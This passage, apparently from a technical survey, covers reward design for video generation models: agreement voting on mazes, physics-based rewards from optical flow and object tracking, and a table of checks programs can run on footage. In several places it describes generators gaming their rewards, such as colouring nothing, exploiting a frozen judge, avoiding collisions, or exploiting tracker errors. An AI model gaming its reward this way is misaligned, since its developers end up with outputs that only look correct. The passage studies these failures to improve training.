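On mazes, training with a reward based on the true layout reached 98.9%, only 3.3 points more than training with a reward based on agreement. The trained model also solved 81% of mazes larger than any it had trained on. After training, a single video did better than a vote among ten videos had before training, probably in part because the fine-tuned model supplied better winning answers for the reinforcement learning stage.

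The winning answers have to stay fixed because, if the vote changed along with the model, the model could raise its reward by always giving the same wrong answer, such as colouring nothing at all. Chen and Pan found that an image generator can exploit even a frozen copy of its own judge. Fixed answers are harder to exploit because a program compares each new answer with a stored one, with no neural network scoring it.

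Agreement between videos can't correct an error that they all share. A maze path that appeared in at least four of the ten videos was valid 90% of the time, compared with 24.8% for a path that appeared only once. Most of the remaining maze failures occurred at holes that the path entered in every video for that maze. In segmentation, even a pixel that was coloured in all ten videos belonged to the right object only 64.6% of the time.

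Voting also requires a model that is fairly good to begin with. On FlowFree, where only 2.4% of videos were correct, the most common answer would usually be wrong. Veo 3 showed the same problem on reflected and rotated objects, where voting made its results worse. Voting can therefore make a model more reliable at tasks it often gets right, but harder tasks need a verifier with access to the rules or the answer.

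Stopping after 20 of 49 denoising steps and reading the answers at that point reduced the time per video from 164 to 78 seconds and changed the segmentation score by no more than 0.002. Reinforcement learning on mazes took around 200 H100 GPU-hours.

### Rewards from physical laws

Real-world motion doesn't come with explicit rules as a puzzle does, but physics predicts some of it exactly. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, used the fact that an object moving under constant forces has constant acceleration. They studied falling and thrown objects and objects sliding up or down a ramp.

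A network first estimates the optical flow, which is how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. If $\phi_t$ is the flow at frame $t$, the error is

$$E = \left\|\phi_{t+1} - 2\phi_t + \phi_{t-1}\right\|^2$$

For example, an object that moves 2, 5 and then 8 pixels in successive frames speeds up by 3 each time. The formula gives 8 − 10 + 2 = 0, so there is no error. If the object moves 2, 5 and then 5 pixels, the result is −3, and the error is 9.

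The formula also gives zero error for an object that hovers in the air or has disappeared. Le and colleagues saw generated objects vanish when they trained with this reward, so they added a second reward that compares the visual features of each frame with those of a simulated video. They call it mass conservation, although it measures the object's appearance rather than its mass. This comparison also has to rule out objects that accelerate upwards, which the formula accepts.

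The researchers report more plausible motion in all five situations, including at heights, speeds and levels of friction outside the training range. But both the training and the main tests used simulated two-second clips with a fixed side view. This simple calculation would fail if the camera moved, because the background would move too.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PhysRVG*, compared generated videos with real ones. Their model sees the first five frames of a clip and continues it. A person marks the object in the first frame, and a tracking network follows it through both the real and the generated video. For a single object, the reward is

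$$R = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_t w_t \left\| p_t^{\text{real}} - p_t^{\text{generated}} \right\|$$

where $p_t$ is the object's position in frame $t$ and $w_t$ is a weight. When every frame had the same weight, the model learned to produce simple straight motion and avoid complicated collisions. The researchers then gave more weight to frames around a collision, which the program recognises by a sudden change in acceleration. When a whole group of videos strayed too far from the real path, they also trained the model to imitate the real video. This helps with the same difficulty as FlowFree, where the model rarely produces anything worth rewarding.

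On the researchers' own benchmark, objects in the trained model's videos were an average of 15 pixels from their real positions, compared with 113 for Magi-1, another model that continues a clip. The other models' results aren't comparable because those models started from a single image, which doesn't show how fast an object is moving.

The 15-pixel figure measures almost the same thing that the training rewarded. On VideoPhy-2, a separate test of physical common sense, the trained model scored 0.44, Magi-1 scored 0.38, and Kling 2.5, working from a single image, scored 0.41. General physical plausibility therefore probably improved much less than position accuracy.

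### What programs can check in real footage

*Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of post-training, describes four sources of physical rewards: measurements such as optical flow, learned models of physical plausibility, scores taken from a network's internal state during generation, and checks that the scene's geometry stays consistent. The table lists some properties that a program can currently check with a fixed rule, under the right conditions.

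| Property | Check | Conditions | What it can miss or misjudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object follows the right path | Track it and compare its positions with a reference video | The object stays visible, and there is a reference for the same scene | Other paths that would also be realistic |
| Acceleration is constant | Compare the flow in successive frames | Fixed camera and constant forces | Objects that hover or vanish |
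| The background stays the same | Compare its pixels with the first frame | Fixed camera and steady light | Mistakes in the moving parts |
| The scene keeps its 3D shape | Match points between frames and measure how far they are from where they should be | Most of the scene is still | Real movement that looks like an error |

These checks are less exact than those for a Python program or a coloured square. All except the pixel comparison depend on a network to track objects, estimate motion or reconstruct the scene, and a generator could exploit that network's errors.

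A reference video can also replace explicit rules. For robot navigation, Liu and colleagues rewarded videos whose frames resembled those of a real journey in content and order. The paths in the tuned model's videos had roughly half the error of those in the untuned model's. But this reward would penalise a video in which the robot takes a different route that works just as well.

Zhang and colleagues chose rigid objects because the objects' positions are easy to measure and their starting motion determines where they go. Liquids, cloth and people meet neither condition well. Developers could not use any of these rules to check whether a person in a video has rolled a burrito properly, so training on such tasks still requires human or learned judges.
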